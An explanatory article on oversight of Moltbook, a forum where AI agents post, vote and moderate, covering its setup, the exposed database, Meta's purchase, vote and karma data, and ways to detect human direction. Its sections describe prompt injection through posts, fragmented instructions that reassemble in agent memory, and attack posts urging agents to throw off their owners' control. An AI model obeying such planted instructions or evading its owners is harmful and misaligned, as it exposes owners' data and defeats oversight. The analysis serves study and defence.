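# Human oversight of platforms where AI agents post, vote and moderate

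## What is a platform run by AI agents, and where do people fit in?

A platform run by AI agents is a website where software does most of what users and staff do on an ordinary social network. It writes the posts, votes on them and, in some cases, removes them. The best-known example is Moltbook, a forum that the American entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened on 28 January 2026. It resembles Reddit and groups threads into topic communities called submolts. Its rules allow only AI agents to post, comment and vote, while people may only read.

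An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools and a memory, so that it can act without a new human request each time. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text when somebody types a question, an agent can start on a timer, open a web page, post a comment and stop while its owner is asleep.

Besides the posts themselves, a forum depends on moderation and ranking. Moderation means deciding which posts and accounts to remove, hide, limit or leave alone. Ranking means deciding the order in which posts appear, and so which ones people read. On a site with millions of posts, ranking can matter as much as removal, because almost nobody reads a post ranked below ten thousand others.

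Human oversight of a platform run by AI agents combines monitoring, which is finding out what happens, with correction, which is changing it. Different people often do these two jobs. A researcher can download millions of Moltbook posts but cannot remove any of them, while the company that can shut the site down may not know that anything has gone wrong. A person's ability to monitor or correct therefore depends largely on their role. Outside observers are the researchers, journalists and members of the public who can read the platform but have no power over it. An agent owner configures an agent, connects it to the platform and can switch it off. The platform operator runs the servers, writes the rules and can suspend accounts.

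### How an agent joins Moltbook and what it does there

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that the developer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025. It has also been called Clawdbot and Moltbot. The program runs on the owner's computer, uses a language model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, and can work with the owner's files and messaging apps. It keeps its settings in plain text files. One of them records the agent's name, avatar and tone of voice, which the owner and agent choose in their first conversation, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026). At the start of each session, the agent loads its log for that day and the day before.

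An OpenClaw agent joins Moltbook by installing a skill, a bundle of written instructions that gives it a new ability. The programmer Simon Willison described the procedure two days after the launch in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026). The owner sends the agent one line of text with a link to a file on Moltbook's server. The agent reads the file, downloads the skill, and registers an account through the site's API, the interface that programs use in place of web pages. It then sends the owner a claim link, and the owner confirms ownership by posting on X. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.3 million Moltbook posts, also describes an email check. A person is needed only to send the first line of text and complete this verification.

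From then on, the agent runs on a heartbeat, a timer that wakes it at intervals to carry out a checklist. OpenClaw's heartbeat fires every 30 minutes unless the owner changes it. The Moltbook skill adds a step to that checklist. If enough time has passed since its last visit, the agent fetches an instruction file from Moltbook's server and follows it. The minimum wait between visits was four hours at launch and 30 minutes in the version that Zerhoudi and colleagues document.

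An instruction file is a text file that agents fetch from the platform and follow. Moltbook's heartbeat file, for example, has the agent check the feed, then optionally comment, and then optionally write a post. The feed can be sorted by "Hot", "New" or "Top". Agents can also vote on posts, and each upvote adds one point to the posting account's karma, while each downvote subtracts one. Submolts have their own owners and moderators, who can pin or feature posts, according to *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026). Because the rules reserve accounts for agents, agents do much of this curation.

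After setup, an owner doesn't have to do anything more, but can intervene as much as they like, even dictating a post word for word. A dictated post looks the same on the page as one the agent wrote on its own. According to *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, a Platformer newsletter column from the site's first week, it can be impossible to tell how much a person influenced any given post.

The instruction file gives the operator unusual influence over the agents. A human forum's administrator has to persuade or punish people to change their behavior, while Moltbook's operator can edit one text file that agents across the world fetch at their next visit. Zerhoudi and colleagues trace several large swings in activity to such edits. Willison warned that if the site's owner turned malicious, or an intruder took over the server, every connected agent would fetch its instructions from that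 person.

### Prompt injection and Sybil accounts

Prompt injection is one of two kinds of abuse that recur on platforms of this type. It works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is reading as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. If someone hides an instruction in a web page or a message, an agent that reads the text may carry it out. On Moltbook, any post could contain such an instruction, and the agents that read it may have access to their owners' email and files.

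Platformer's column also reports a warning from the security company Palo Alto Networks that an attacker can split an instruction into fragments that each look harmless. An agent with lasting memory stores the fragments, and they combine into a working command days later. The problem is worse for moderation, because a model that moderates has to read the posts it judges, and an attacker can address a post to it.

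Sybil accounts are many accounts that one party controls and presents as independent. Creating them with software takes very little effort. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Gal Nagli, a researcher at the security company Wiz, said he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts on Moltbook. On a site where votes affect ranking, a party with a thousand accounts can vote a thousand times. Sybil accounts also make participant counts, the simplest form of monitoring, unreliable.

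### Clawd Clawderberg and the people behind it

Schlicht's own OpenClaw agent is named Clawd Clawderberg, a play on the name of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. It wrote the site's code on Schlicht's instructions, and Schlicht has said he wrote none of it himself. According to *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI’s latest Pandora’s box* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he told the New York Times that he wanted to give his agent a purpose beyond to-do lists and email. After the launch, the agent stayed on as administrator. The Boston radio station WBUR (2026) reported that the agent introduced new users to the site and its policies. Schlicht told NBC News that it also deleted spam and quietly limited abusive accounts without asking him.

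Moltbook is one of the few public forums whose founder has said that an agent had the power to remove content. The evidence for how the agent used that power is thin. The claim comes from the founder, Schlicht, whose company, Octane AI, sells AI agents to online shops, and Lichtenberg notes that Moltbook was a very good advertisement for such products. In the data collected by Zerhoudi and colleagues, 10 percent of posts and about 1 percent of comments carry a spam flag, so some filtering was taking place. But none of the status fields they list records who or what set the flag, so an outsider can't tell from them whether an agent, a fixed rule or a person was responsible.

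People kept much of the control over the site. Schlicht conceived it, gave the agent its instructions and administrator's powers, and could take both away. When security researchers found a serious fault, they wrote to a person, and people made the decision to sell the site. On any reading of these reports, the agent's autonomy covered routine work within limits that Schlicht had set and could change.

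### The exposed database

The fault became known within four days of the launch. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, published in early February 2026, describes how the company's researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and found a database key in the code of its web pages. Such a key can safely be public if the database has rules that limit what each visitor may read or change, but Moltbook's database had no such rules. Anyone with the key could read the login tokens of 1.5 million registered agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, a few of which contained passwords for other services.

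Visitors could also write to the database, which Wiz's researchers proved by changing the text of a live post. This was the more serious part of the problem because agents read those posts and may act on them, so an intruder could have exposed thousands of agents to hidden instructions at once.

Wiz first contacted Moltbook by direct message on X at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook's team secured the first tables by 23:29, but Wiz then found that outsiders could still edit posts. The team made the last repair at 01:00, just over three hours after the first message. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same fault independently, and the news site 404 Media reported it that day. Schlicht briefly took the site offline and reset every agent's key, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*.

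Outsiders noticed the exposed database, which the operator had missed despite having full access to its own system. Once the two were in contact, the operator fixed it quickly, but the fix could not verify earlier data. Wiz points out that the open write access puts in question the posts, votes and karma scores from the whole period of exposure. Any study that relies on Moltbook's first days is open to the same doubt. The database also showed that the 1.5 million agents had about 17,000 human owners.

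### Sale to Meta, and the site at the end of 2026

Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook. It did not disclose the price, and it hired Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr (Fortune, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook*, 2026). They joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research division. The law firm Goodwin (2026) says it advised Octane AI on the deal, which suggests that Octane AI, Schlicht's company, was the seller.

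Meta seems to have been less interested in the conversations than in the link between agents and people. In a post quoted in The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents*, Meta executive Vishal Shah described the site as a registry "where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". Within a week, Meta had rewritten the terms of service. They give agents no legal standing, set a minimum age of 13 for users, and make people fully responsible for what their agents do, Digital Today reported. Meta also reportedly cancelled all existing keys, so a human had to verify each agent again before it could return.

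Meta said in March that existing customers could keep using Moltbook "temporarily". As of early December 2026, the site is still running and Meta still owns it.

The site's size depends on what one counts. In June 2026 its counter showed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839, about 7 percent, had a human verification. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised in October) counts roughly 185,000 active agents, with over 4 million posts and 19 million comments between them. The study by Zerhoudi and colleagues, which ended on 9 March, found 120,811 accounts that had ever written a post. These independent counts are much closer to the number of verified agents than to the number registered. The headline figures of early 2026, which passed 1.5 million within a week, were high because accounts were easy to open.

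### Who can see and change what

| | Can see | Cannot see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside observer | Public posts, comments, scores and profiles; the instruction files | Private messages; how owners have configured their agents | Nothing directly; can archive, publish findings and report faults |
| Agent owner | Everything public, plus the settings, memory and logs of the owner's own agent | Other owners' settings; the operator's internal records | The agent's settings, model and heartbeat; can remove the skill or switch the agent off |
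| Platform operator | The full database, including owners' email addresses, private messages and individual votes | Settings and memory files on owners' computers | Instruction files, rate limits, ranking and terms; can remove posts, suspend accounts, reset keys and take the site offline |

*Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) explains that the files defining an agent's character and orders sit on private machines and are not accessible from Moltbook. Meta, the site's operator, therefore cannot read what an owner has told an agent to do, even though it can give instructions to every agent on the site. It can shut an account, but the agent keeps running on its owner's computer and can act elsewhere.

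Agents have to be able to fetch the instruction files, so outside observers can fetch them too. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 copies saved by the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and identified six changes to the instructions over 40 days. Few human platforms expose their operators' decisions in this way. This access is a by-product of the design, and the operator could end it by serving the files only to agents that log in.

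The companies that supply the language models are outside the platform, but they also affect what appears on it because they can block some outputs before these reach any forum. Willison quotes a post in which an agent reported that its text became garbled whenever it tried to explain an old games console's copy protection. He thought the cause was a content filter at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

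### Other platforms, by who writes, ranks and removes

Platforms vary in how much they leave to AI agents, and Moltbook is near the high end. Agents write the posts there, their votes feed the ranking, and an agent has done at least some of the content removal. On Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, a single model, Grok, writes the articles and reviews the corrections that readers propose. In Community Notes, X's system for adding context to misleading posts, people and AI programs both write notes, people rate them, and a published formula determines from the ratings which notes to show. On Wikipedia, people do most of the writing, bots undo vandalism in bulk, and human administrators can delete a page or block a bot.

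The two encyclopedias have one article per subject and no feed to sort, so the nearest equivalent to ranking is the power to decide whose version of an article stands. On Wikipedia, editors who can revert a bot have that power, while on Grokipedia it belongs largely to the model that wrote the article. Votes matter most on Moltbook, where the same population of agents writes the posts and casts the votes.

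## Do agents' votes and replies filter out bad content?

Moltbook copies Reddit's design, which leaves much of the quality control to users, who vote on posts and argue with those they think are wrong. If agents did this well, human overseers could leave routine filtering to them. So far, agents' votes on Moltbook carry very little information about quality. The evidence on replies is more mixed. Agents object to some bad posts, but their objections rarely seem to change anything.

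### How votes become a ranking

A list sorted by votes alone would soon fill up with old posts, which have had the most time to collect them. Forums therefore weigh votes against age. Reddit once published its code, and Miller (2015), in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, examined the formula behind its "hot" order. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, the score is

hot = log10(upvotes − downvotes) + t / 45,000

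where t is the time of posting, in seconds since a fixed date in December 2005. The site lists posts from the highest score to the lowest. A post's score doesn't fall as it ages. Newer posts simply start with a larger t and overtake it.

The logarithm adds one point for every tenfold increase in votes. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post also gains one point for appearing 12.5 hours later. A post with 100 net votes therefore ties with a post that has 10 net votes and appeared 12.5 hours later, and with one that has a single net vote and appeared 25 hours later. The documentation for an MIT forum built on Reddit's code, mitodl's *Sorting*, describes the same relation between votes and time.

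Early votes raise a post's ranking far more than later ones. A post's second vote lifts it as much as being posted 3.8 hours later would, while its 101st lifts it only as much as being posted about three minutes later. Anyone who controls ten accounts can give a new post a 12.5-hour advantage over a rival with one vote.

The formula gives a post with one net vote or none zero points for its votes, so its place depends only on time. In an older version of the code, which the programmers' site Coderwall reprints, posts with exactly zero net votes lost their time points too and fell to the bottom.

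This matters on Moltbook because 53.9 percent of the posts that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected had no upvotes. The later Reddit formula would sort those posts by time, newest first. In the week after 25 February 2026, agents published 31,629 posts a day, or about 22 a minute, so a typical page of the newest 25 posts would cover little more than a minute. An agent that checked the page every half hour would see 25 of roughly 660 new posts. Under those conditions, an account gets attention mainly by posting often.

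Some agents read only the newest posts. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) instructed its test agents to fetch the 25 newest posts, find three of interest, comment, and upvote everything they found interesting. An agent following these instructions never sees most of the site's posts, so it never votes on them.

Moltbook does not appear to have published its own formula for ranking "hot" posts. A copy of its instruction file for agents, hosted by LM Studio, a company that makes software for running language models, lists four sort orders (hot, new, top and rising) without explaining how the site calculates "hot". The posts that Zerhoudi and colleagues crawled have a "hot_score" field, so an outside observer could try to work out the formula, but the operator could change it at any time without telling anyone.

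Whatever formula ranked the hot feed, it did not behave like Reddit's. Researchers found posts that stayed at the top for more than 17 days, according to The Decoder's *Moltbook the thriving social network for AI agents*. Under Reddit's formula, a post needs ten times as many votes for every 12.5 hours of age to keep up with a new one, so a 17-day-old post would need more than 10^32 times the votes of a fresh one. The feed was supposed to rotate posts, but the rotation seems to have been broken. Agents kept returning on their timers, found the same posts at the top, and commented on them again.

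### How agents vote

Zerhoudi and colleagues have the largest count of votes, covering 40 days to 9 March 2026.

| | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Number collected | 1,312,238 | about 6.7 million |
| Share with no upvote | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Mean upvotes | 2.40 | 0.13 |
| Total upvotes | 3,156,630 | 851,483 |
| Total downvotes | 19,340 | 1,084 |

The shortage of downvotes is the more serious problem for filtering. On Reddit, downvotes typically make up 10 to 20 percent of all votes. On Moltbook, agents cast fewer than one downvote for every hundred upvotes on posts, and only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received any downvotes. Without downvotes, a forum can promote good posts but can't push bad ones down, so a scam with no upvotes has the same score of zero as an honest post that nobody noticed.

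These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem about whether the agents can tell a good post from a bad one. Commenting was part of the heartbeat checklist from the start, but upvoting became an explicit step only around 1 March, after which comment upvotes rose slightly. The Decoder also reports that a new vote cancelled an earlier one, which would have kept the totals low however often agents voted.

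The votes that did register had little to do with a post's length or whether it included a link. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that upvotes had a correlation of 0.063 with word count and 0.018 with the presence of a link, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.000 between length and score in the site's first nine days.

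Length is a poor measure of quality, though, so agents might ignore it and still vote sensibly. Longer posts did get a response much more often. Of the posts with more than 500 words, 84.8 percent got one, compared with 16.6 percent of those with ten words or fewer. But the number of upvotes depended on something other than length.

A high score may mostly reflect how easy a post was to find. Zerhoudi and colleagues found only one substantial correlation, of 0.317, between upvotes and the number of comments. They suggest a feedback loop in which a few early votes lift a post in the feed, more agents see it, and some of those agents comment or vote.

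### Karma and quality

Karma adds up votes over an account's whole history, so it should be more reliable than the score of any one post, but on Moltbook it is very unevenly spread and the accounts with the most have posted little. The median agent has 1 point. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, the top account has about 235,000 points and has written four posts. The top five accounts together hold 551,000 points and average ten posts each. The researchers conclude that these accounts did not earn their karma by taking part. They may be right, but a few posts with greatly inflated scores would produce the same pattern, and Moltbook had some of those in its first week.

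There is some evidence on the other side. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between karma and follower count, and interprets it as a sign that agents choose to follow accounts with a good record. Zerhoudi and colleagues put the same correlation at 0.001. The difference probably comes from the samples, since a few accounts with very high karma and few followers can pull a correlation toward zero. Even the higher figure would only show that accounts with more karma tend to have more followers, which could happen because agents follow accounts that keep appearing at the top of the feed.

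A better test compares karma with an assessment of what the agents write. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) did this while testing its own rating system. The researchers had a language model, Gemma, score three comments from each of Moltbook's 5,000 most active commenters against a written scale. Most agents did well, with 73 percent scoring above 0.65 out of 1 and about 10 percent scoring below 0.35. The weak comments were mostly lazy or self-promoting rather than malicious.

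Karma did not distinguish low-scoring agents from high-scoring ones. An agent's judged quality had a correlation of 0.02 with its karma and 0.03 with its upvotes. Median karma was 117 in the low-scoring group and 116 in the high-scoring group.

Scoring only three comments per agent adds noise, which weakens the correlation, but not enough to explain a figure this low. Even if three quarters of the variation in the quality scores were random, the true correlation would be only about 0.04. A mismatch between the two measures is a more serious concern. The model scored comments, but agents earn most of their karma from posts, so an agent with thoughtful posts and careless comments would wrongly look like a failure of the karma system.

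The judge was also a model. Chard and colleagues had a second model, Claude Sonnet, rescore 3,306 of the comments. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.85 and differed most in the middle of the scale, so the result is unlikely to depend on one model's quirks. The study has no human ratings, so it doesn't show whether people would agree with either model. The safest reading for an outside observer is that karma doesn't indicate which active agents write good comments.

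### Votes for hostile posts

Some researchers think voting on Moltbook promoted bad posts instead of filtering them out. Zhang and colleagues used pattern matching to find attacks among 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from 28 January to 5 February. They counted prompt injection, attempts to steal data, and "social engineering" as attacks, and the last category included posts urging agents to throw off their owners' control. Attack posts had an average score of 309.3 and drew 8.0 comments, compared with 51.3 and 3.8 for other posts.

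The sixfold difference in average score is sensitive to a few very high scores. The four highest-scoring posts on the site, all of which Zhang and colleagues class as social engineering, had between 586,000 and 731,000 points each. Spread over all 15,915 attacks that the detector found, those four posts would add 174 points to the average. The typical attack post may have scored little higher than other posts.

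Those four scores are also hard to believe. The data included about 27,000 agents at the time, and outsiders could edit the site's database until 1 February. One agent published working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system to send 50 votes at once. Zerhoudi and colleagues, whose crawl covers the same early period, found no post with more than 7,858 upvotes, so Moltbook may later have deleted the inflated posts or corrected their counts. Faked votes are also a failure of the filter, but they aren't evidence of what agents prefer.

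A comparison from the longer crawl avoids most of these problems. Zerhoudi and colleagues used an automated classifier to label toxic, manipulative and malicious content, then looked at the ten accounts that produced the most of it. Those accounts had received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, a ratio of 368 to 1, compared with about 189 to 1 for the average account. The classifier surely made mistakes, but they could hide an effective penalty only if it was wrong about nearly everything these accounts wrote.

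Votes did seem to work against cryptocurrency spam. In Zhang and colleagues' data, posts that mention cryptocurrency averaged 34.3 points and other posts 96.3, although the four giant posts may account for a good part of that gap too. In the clearest case, 136 account names made 2,411 posts with an identical command to create units of a token called CLAW, and those posts averaged 1.3 points. But a low score doesn't remove a post from the "new" feed, and the accounts could keep posting.

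### Replies as correction

Agents can also correct each other in replies, where the case for self-regulation is stronger. In *Emergent Decentralized Regulation in a Purely Synthetic Society*, Manik and Wang (2026) asked whether posts that tell other agents to do things attract more pushback. They counted the phrases in each post that matched a list of 38 patterns for instructions and commands, capping the count at ten. They then sorted 5,712 comments into affirming, corrective, hostile and neutral replies using fixed text rules.

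More directive posts in this sample attracted more corrective replies, but the effect was small. For each standard deviation of extra directive language, the odds of a corrective reply rose by a factor of 1.136 (95 percent interval 1.043 to 1.237). The model accounted for similarity among comments under the same post. If 10 percent of replies to an ordinary post were corrective, a post one standard deviation more directive would get about 11.2 percent.

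Manik and Wang tested whether corrective replies reduce directive language by comparing the comments in a thread during the 12 hours before and after its first corrective reply. Only 32 threads had comments in both periods and some directive language in the first. In those threads, the average number of directive phrases per comment fell by 0.182, but the interval runs from a fall of 0.358 to a rise of 0.013, so it includes no change. The median fell more clearly. However, some decline was likely even without any correction, because the researchers chose threads that already contained directive language, and an unusually high count tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. They also followed individual agents after a corrective reply and found no clear change in how those agents wrote.

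Another limitation, which Manik and Wang acknowledge, is that the pattern list measures a post's form and not its intent. A harmless installation guide could score as high as an instruction to hand over a password. More correction under directive posts therefore doesn't necessarily mean more correction under dangerous ones.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, go further and say that agents enforce the norms of their communities. They tested this on a flood of automated posts creating tokens, which made up 57.2 percent of the million or so posts in their data. Agents published 356,389 of them on 9 February alone. In 160 submolts that had nothing to do with tokens, they found 886 posts discussing the flood, of which 305 were complaints. One agent complained that its feed was "90% JSON blobs", referring to the data format of the token commands. Complaints came even from submolts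 that the flood had not reached.

This is good evidence that agents notice spam and object to it without anyone organizing them. "Enforcement" overstates this, because the study counts only verbal objections and doesn't show that anyone removed a post, limited an account or persuaded a spammer to stop. The 305 complaints are also very few compared with almost 600,000 token posts, although the two counts cover different parts of the site.

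"Norm" also has a special meaning here. Feng and colleagues grouped similar posts within each submolt, then had a language model judge whether the ten most typical posts in each group shared a clear pattern. By that test, 130 of 189 submolts had at least one norm. The token commands also passed, because thousands of identical posts form a clear pattern. A submolt can therefore have a norm because its members share a standard or because one program keeps posting the same thing.

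Zerhoudi and colleagues' results are much less encouraging. They used a classifier trained on human arguments to compare comments with the posts they answer, and found no argumentative connection in 64.6 percent of cases and a conflict in 0.01 percent. Much of the difference between this result and the two more hopeful ones comes from what each study counts. If a post gives a risky instruction and a comment advises care with passwords, Manik and Wang would probably count the comment as a correction. The argument classifier might find no conflict, because the comment doesn't contradict anything in the post. The complaints in *MoltNet* are mostly separate posts about spam, so a study of comments and the posts they answer would miss them.

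The samples differ just as much. Manik and Wang's 5,712 comments come from the public archive that Zhang and colleagues also used, and that archive held 345,580 comments after nine days. Zerhoudi and colleagues had 6.7 million, many of them from automated accounts that answer within seconds. Half the first comments in their data arrived in under a minute. Corrective replies could be fairly common among a few thousand early comments and extremely rare among the millions that followed.

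Zhang and colleagues' figure for attack posts lies between these extremes and is the most relevant to filtering. They classed 7.5 percent of replies to attacks as defensive, meaning a warning or a report, 4.9 percent as going along with the attack, and 17.0 percent as treating the post as an interesting philosophical question. At those average rates, an attack post with forty replies would get about three defensive replies and two that go along with it.

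A warning can change an author's behavior only if the author reads it. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 91.4 percent of authors never commented in their own threads again, and in 85.6 percent of threads with comments, no comment received a reply. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) compared Moltbook with Reddit and found that challenged agents almost never returned to the conversation. When they did, they often made a real correction. The models could evidently admit and fix mistakes, but they seldom had the chance because of how their owners and the platform ran them.

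A warning might still help other readers, including people. On Reddit, upvotes would move a good warning to the top of the thread. Because 97.3 percent of Moltbook's comments are at zero, a warning there has no such advantage over the automated replies around it, and an agent or person who reads only the first few comments may never see it.

### What votes and feeds do to the agents

Votes can change what agents post later as well as sort existing posts. In *MoltNet*, Feng and colleagues compare what agents wrote before and after their most upvoted post. Among 9,214 agents with a usable profile, 71 percent wrote posts that were less like their stated persona afterward. Feng and colleagues interpret this as drift toward whatever earns approval, and *The Moltbook Files* (2026) likewise describes agents shifting toward content that others upvote. The comparison doesn't establish that votes caused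 the drift, because agents on Moltbook moved away from their personas over time anyway, and some of the change would have happened without votes.

A controlled experiment can separate the two. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) ran one on a small simulated network called PV-SST. Each trial had 12 agents with different personas, initially split evenly on a question of platform policy, such as whether to label AI content. Over six rounds, the agents wrote short posts, voted on each other's posts, and updated their opinions. In one condition, an agent saw only the topic. In another, it also saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by the other agents' likes. The researchers ran 448 trials across these and two other conditions, using seven open-weight models, and fixed their analysis in advance.

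Agents that saw the ranked feed used more similar words. Similarity was measured on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives distinctive words more weight than common ones, and it rose by 0.008 in the four main models and 0.011 in three larger ones. The effect is small, but it appeared in both groups of models and on all four topics. In the smaller models, agents holding one side's view were also 3.9 percentage points less likely to keep it, but the result for the larger models was inconclusive.

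The experiment can't show whether ranking caused the convergence, because the agents with a ranked feed were also the only ones who saw any posts. Reading each other's posts might have had the same effect without ranking. Usman and Williamson propose adding an unranked feed to test this. Until someone does, it would be premature to conclude that votes make agents sound alike on PV-SST or Moltbook.

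The experiment's other two conditions are relevant to Sybil accounts. In one, a single hostile account argued for one side. In the other, four accounts shared that task, but each agent still saw exactly one hostile post per round. With exposure equal, the four accounts were not reliably more persuasive than the one, which suggests that extra accounts help an attacker mainly by increasing exposure. On Moltbook, they can do this easily by casting early votes and filling the "new" feed with posts.

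## Can an observer tell who is behind a post?

An agent that tells others to hand over their passwords may be running a thief's script, playing a character that its owner described in a settings file, or using a language model that tends to write such things with little prompting. The post can look the same in each case, but the remedy is different. Suspending accounts may stop a thief's campaign for a while. An owner can rewrite a settings file in a minute. A tendency of the model will keep appearing in other people's agents until the company that trained the model corrects it or the platform operator changes the instruction that triggers it.

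Overseers need to know who or what produced a post and on whose instruction. On an ordinary forum, this mainly means telling people from bots. Almost every Moltbook account is automated to some extent, so overseers have to judge how far a person directed it, which is harder.

Who is behind a post is usually a matter of degree. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that a harmful post may come from the beliefs and posting rules in an owner's settings files rather than from the agent's own tendencies. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 owners, all of whom had given their agents guidance or source material. Some supplied new material whenever their agent's posts became repetitive. A post by such an agent is partly the owner's work, even if the owner never saw it.

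Little of an owner's influence on an agent is visible from outside. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) compared agents with their owners on 43 features and found resemblances even among 5,278 agents whose public profiles had no description.

### Ning Li's timing method

The best-known attempt to detect human direction from public data relies on posting times. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reasoned that an agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person prompts an agent whenever they have the time or an idea. Li measured evenness with the coefficient of variation:

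coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / mean gap

Suppose an agent's posts are 4, 4, 4.5 and 3.5 hours apart. The mean gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.35 hours, so the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is about 0.09. Another agent's gaps are 0.1, 9, 0.2 and 14.7 hours, with a mean of 6 hours, a standard deviation of about 6.19 hours and a coefficient of about 1.03. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced.

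The data cover 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts in Moltbook's first two weeks. Li used only post times because agents can answer a mention immediately, so including comments would obscure the posting rhythm. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent fell below 0.5 and 54.8 percent above 1.0. The other 82 percent of accounts had posted too little to classify, so the "autonomous" group, those below 0.5, is 1,510 accounts, less than 3 percent of the total.

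### What even and uneven timing can show

Evenly timed posts are good evidence that an account is automated, but not that it acts independently of a person. Someone can write twenty advertisements and schedule one every four hours, and the account will have a coefficient near zero. Li's data may contain such cases. In one group of 156 similar posts about minting CLAW, the token behind some of the site's most repetitive spam, 64 percent came from accounts with even timing. Lai and colleagues chose to interview owners whose agents ran on a regular schedule, and all of those owners had influenced what their agents wrote.

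Uneven timing is even weaker evidence. *Autoreflection* (2026) accepts Li's point about regular posting but lists ordinary reasons why an agent might post irregularly: someone mentions it, the site limits its requests, its owner closes the laptop or runs out of paid model use, or it checks the site and decides not to post.

The last of these has a large effect on the coefficient. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts on a random half of its visits. Over a long period, its coefficient will be about 0.71, the square root of one minus the chance of posting. The coefficient would fall below Li's threshold of 0.5 only if the agent posted on more than three-quarters of its visits. An agent that posts only when it has something worth posting would land in the ambiguous range without any human involvement.

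Li's method also assumes a heartbeat interval of four hours or more, but Moltbook cut the interval to 30 minutes in its instruction file on 5 February, during the study. An agent that followed both versions exactly, with ten gaps of four hours and then forty of half an hour, would have a coefficient of variation of 1.17 and count as human-influenced.

The upper threshold can fail badly for the busiest accounts on the site. Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the same coefficient for the 100 most active agents still running in March, and 99 of them were irregular. Yet most acted at intervals far too short for a person, and the busiest performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. These programs worked in rapid bursts with long pauses between them. The comparison with Li isn't exact, because these actions include comments, but a high coefficient clearly doesn't establish that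 a person is operating the account.

### Did the shutdown confirm the method?

Nobody has a list of Moltbook posts known to be human-directed, so Li tested the method indirectly. If timing reflects human involvement, it might be related to promotional language in the posts or to the kind of X account that owns the agent. Timing was related to neither, with both associations at 0.04 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), well within what chance would produce. The first version of the paper, which Li posted on 7 February, had reported that these signals agreed with timing, but the agreement disappeared with more data.

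Li's explanation is that timing, content and ownership capture different sides of human involvement. That may be right, but it leaves the shutdown after the database leak as the main test. Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours, and every agent needed a new key to post again. Of the accounts that posted within six hours of the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li took this to mean that the people who prompted their agents by hand came back first.

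The comparison figure is odd, since elsewhere in the paper 54.8 percent of accounts are irregular. A more basic problem is that the shutdown itself could have made the returning accounts look irregular. Li describes removing only gaps shorter than a second, so an account that posted both before and after the shutdown would apparently keep a gap of at least 44 hours in its record. An agent that posts exactly every four hours would normally have a coefficient of zero, but if it posted ten times before the shutdown and ten times after, with a 44-hour gap between, its coefficient would be 1.46. Accounts that returned within hours are especially likely to have such a gap, while the thousands of agents that joined later have none.

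The paper is also inconsistent about which agents returned first, so the shutdown is not a convincing validation as it stands. In one passage, the human-influenced agents returned first. In another, the heartbeat agents posted again before their owners had done anything, which the key reset should have made impossible. Li acknowledges that the work took less than three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools and may contain errors.

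Later work has used the measure more cautiously. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of online markets, treats regular timing as a sign of "automation-consistent behavior" but doesn't use it to decide whether a seller acted independently.

### Viral posts and the comment farm

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a lobster-themed religion or declared humanity obsolete. Li searched for the earliest post on each of six such themes and checked the timing of that account's activity. None of the six posts came from a clearly autonomous account.

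That result is weaker than it sounds, because only four of the six first authors had posted enough to classify. Since 15.3 percent of classified accounts counted as autonomous, four accounts drawn at random would include no autonomous accounts about half the time. The keyword search may also have missed the true origins, because its words for the consciousness theme included "existence" and "awareness", which can appear in posts on other subjects.

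Better evidence that people were behind some of this material comes from tracing screenshots to their sources. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, who did this for several of the most widely shared ones. Some led to people's marketing accounts, and others showed posts that had never existed on Moltbook. Tracing individual posts is slow, but unlike a timing statistic, it can identify a responsible person.

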